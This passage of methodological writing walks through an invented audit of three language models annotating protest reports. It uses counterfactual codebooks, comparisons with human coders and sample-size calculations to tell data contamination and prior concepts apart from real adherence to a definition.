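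The researcher collects 250 old reports with published labels and 250 matched reports from after the models' training. Each set has 100 violent demonstrations, 100 peaceful protests and 50 other events. Experts decide the reference labels under both codebooks. Trained coders who haven't seen the answers then take the same test as three models, with half of the coders starting with each codebook. These are the accuracy figures:

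| | Old texts, original codebook | New texts, original codebook | Old texts, altered codebook | New texts, altered codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coders | 92% | 90% | 88% | 86% |
| Model A | 90% | 78% | 86% | 74% |
| Model B | 90% | 88% | 76% | 74% |
| Model C | 90% | 78% | 76% | 64% |

The coders did slightly worse on new texts and with the altered codebook, so both changes made the task harder. To remove this general difficulty, we subtract the coders' fall from each model's:

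excess fall = (model before − model after) − (coders before − coders after)

For Model A, this is (90 − 78) − (92 − 90) = 10 points on new texts and (90 − 86) − (92 − 88) = 0 points on old texts with the altered codebook.

Model A therefore has trouble only with new texts. It follows the altered codebook even on old reports, so it isn't just repeating published labels. It may still use memorized labels when they fit the prompt, or benefit from familiarity with old events in some other way. The researcher should expect about 78% accuracy on future reports, not 90%.

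Model B has an excess fall of 0 on new texts and 10 points with the altered codebook. Leaked test items probably don't explain its original score, but a prior concept, task overlap or surface cues could. Its labels may be good enough for a study that keeps the original codebook, but the researcher shouldn't rely on them after revising it.

Model C has an excess fall of 10 points on both the new reports and the altered codebook. A memorised answer key could cause this, because it doesn't help with new reports and gives wrong labels when the definition changes. A partial leak and a prior concept together could also cause it. The pattern of errors under the altered codebook would help to distinguish these explanations. A memorised key would reproduce the published labels on old reports but leave the model guessing on new ones. A prior concept would lead the model to leave out violent demonstrations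 in old and new reports alike.

A model with no excess fall on either would have passed the test, and the best explanation for its labels would be that it follows the definition, at least for this alteration.

Model B's overall accuracy hides where it went wrong. These are the numbers of correct labels on the new texts:

| | Model B, original codebook | Model B, altered codebook | Coders, original codebook | Coders, altered codebook |
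|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 violent demonstrations | 86 | 54 | 90 | 82 |
| 150 other reports | 134 | 131 | 135 | 133 |
| All 250 reports | 220 | 185 | 225 | 215 |

Nearly all of the fall comes from the violent demonstrations. Under the altered codebook, the number Model B labelled "protest" rose by 40, from 14 to 54, while the coders' number rose by 72, from 10 to 82. Model B responded to the new rule, but only a little more than half as much as the coders did.

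The researcher then runs three smaller tests to find out why:

| | Model B | Coders |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast pairs with both versions right | 51 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Norvels and other gatherings labelled correctly | 164 of 200 | 172 of 200 |
| "Can't tell" when a report doesn't say who was violent | 12 of 40 | 33 of 40 |

Model B did well on pairs like the marchers and the police, so it wasn't relying only on individual words. It also applied the definition of a norvel almost as well as the coders. Its difficulty with the altered codebook therefore probably comes from the familiar meaning of "protest", and a neutral category name might help. A separate problem, shown in the last row, is that the model often picks a label when the report doesn't settle the question.

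### How many texts the tests need

Suppose a model is 85% accurate on old texts, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 75% on new ones, at the usual 5% significance level. With two independent sets of texts, the number needed in each is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.80 × 0.20) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.25)]² / (0.85 − 0.75)² ≈ 250

Here 0.80 is the average of the two accuracies, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the power. Detecting a smaller fall, from 85% to 80%, would take about 900 texts in each set.

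Labelling the same texts under two codebooks takes fewer texts than labelling a separate set under each, because each text is compared with itself. If 14% of the labels go from right to wrong and 4% go from wrong to right, about 140 texts are enough to detect the 10-point fall in accuracy.

Comparing a model's fall with the coders' fall takes more texts, because the coders' fall is uncertain too. If the coders stay at 85% while the model falls from 85% to 75%, the researcher needs about 450 texts in each set to detect the difference, assuming the model's errors and the coders' errors are independent. Averaging several coders reduces this number. In the invented audit, Model B's excess fall of 0 on new texts would have a 95% margin of error of about 7 points if compared with a single coder, so a small leak would still be possible.

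### How the tests can mislead

A changed task may require a skill unrelated to what the evaluation is meant to test. In letter-string puzzles, the solver sees a string of letters change, works out the rule and applies it to another string. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, scrambled the alphabet and found that GPT-3 did much worse while people still did well, which seemed to show that GPT-3 relied on familiar material from its training.

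Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the scrambled version also required counting through an unfamiliar list, which models were bad at. In their experiment, people did better than GPT-4, but GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could write and run code to find each letter's position. The sample of 120 problems was too small to rule out a modest remaining difference, but the need to count clearly explained much of the gap.

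The same problem could affect a codebook that requires "at least 50 participants, not counting police". A wrong label might come from bad arithmetic, and subtracting the human coders' drop in performance wouldn't correct for this, because the arithmetic is easy for them. A control codebook that requires the same arithmetic but agrees with the model's prior concept would help. The researcher can also vary the size of the change. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested people and GPT models on alphabets with 0 to 20 letters out of place. An annotation study could alter one rule, then two, then four.

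People need a fair test as well. Wu and colleagues suggest that people might do worse on the changed tasks under time pressure but recover with enough time, though they didn't test people on them. Coders who have used one codebook for months may also need practice with a new one.

Errors in the reference labels can look like errors by the model. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong under the familiar codebook and 8% under the altered one, because the experts have had less practice with it. The measured accuracy of a model that made no mistakes would then fall from 98% to 92%. The same experts should therefore prepare both sets of labels with equal care. They should also recheck the texts on which the model and coders agree with each other but not with the reference label.

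Small differences between prompts, such as the order of the codebook entries (which He and colleagues varied), can also change the labels. A researcher who alters a rule should also try rewordings that leave every correct label unchanged. If those rewordings change 8% of the model's labels, the altered rule has to change more than 8% for the result to mean much. The prompts should otherwise be identical, and it's best to repeat the comparison with several wordings.

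### What outside tests cannot separate

Some explanations predict the same labels on every text. Suppose one model learned the concept of protest from newspapers and another learned it from thousands of labelled reports. A prior concept explains the first model's labels and task overlap explains the second's, but no set of prompts could tell the two models apart. A model could also follow a collection of cues that matches the definition on every text anyone has tried. More diagnostic items make this less likely but can't rule it out. Mishra and colleagues similarly note that their audit shows which labels a model's answers match, but not what causes those answers inside the model.

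Access to the training data would help with the first problem. Researchers could search it for labelled protest reports and for the codebook. They could learn more by training two copies of a model, one with the labelled reports and one without. If they chose at random which reports to include, the included and excluded reports would differ only by chance, so any large difference in accuracy would come from the training. *LECAT* (2026) also connects training data with behaviour. It sorts the ways text expresses knowledge about a category into five types, and tests whether models remember a category's features, extend them to new cases and apply them in the right context.

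A model's internal activity might show whether it recognises a text from training, but the methods for detecting this aren't reliable yet. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to tell possibly leaked items from clean ones. One result seemed significant (p = 0.0075), but the p-value rose to 0.0745 once Braun accounted for uncertainty in the method's correction. The method also failed to detect leaks in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated.

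Researchers might learn more by looking inside the model for the steps that a definition requires. If they could find the internal activity that represents "the participants were violent", they could change it and see whether the label changed under a codebook that excludes violent events. The same change should make no difference under a codebook that allows both violent and nonviolent events.
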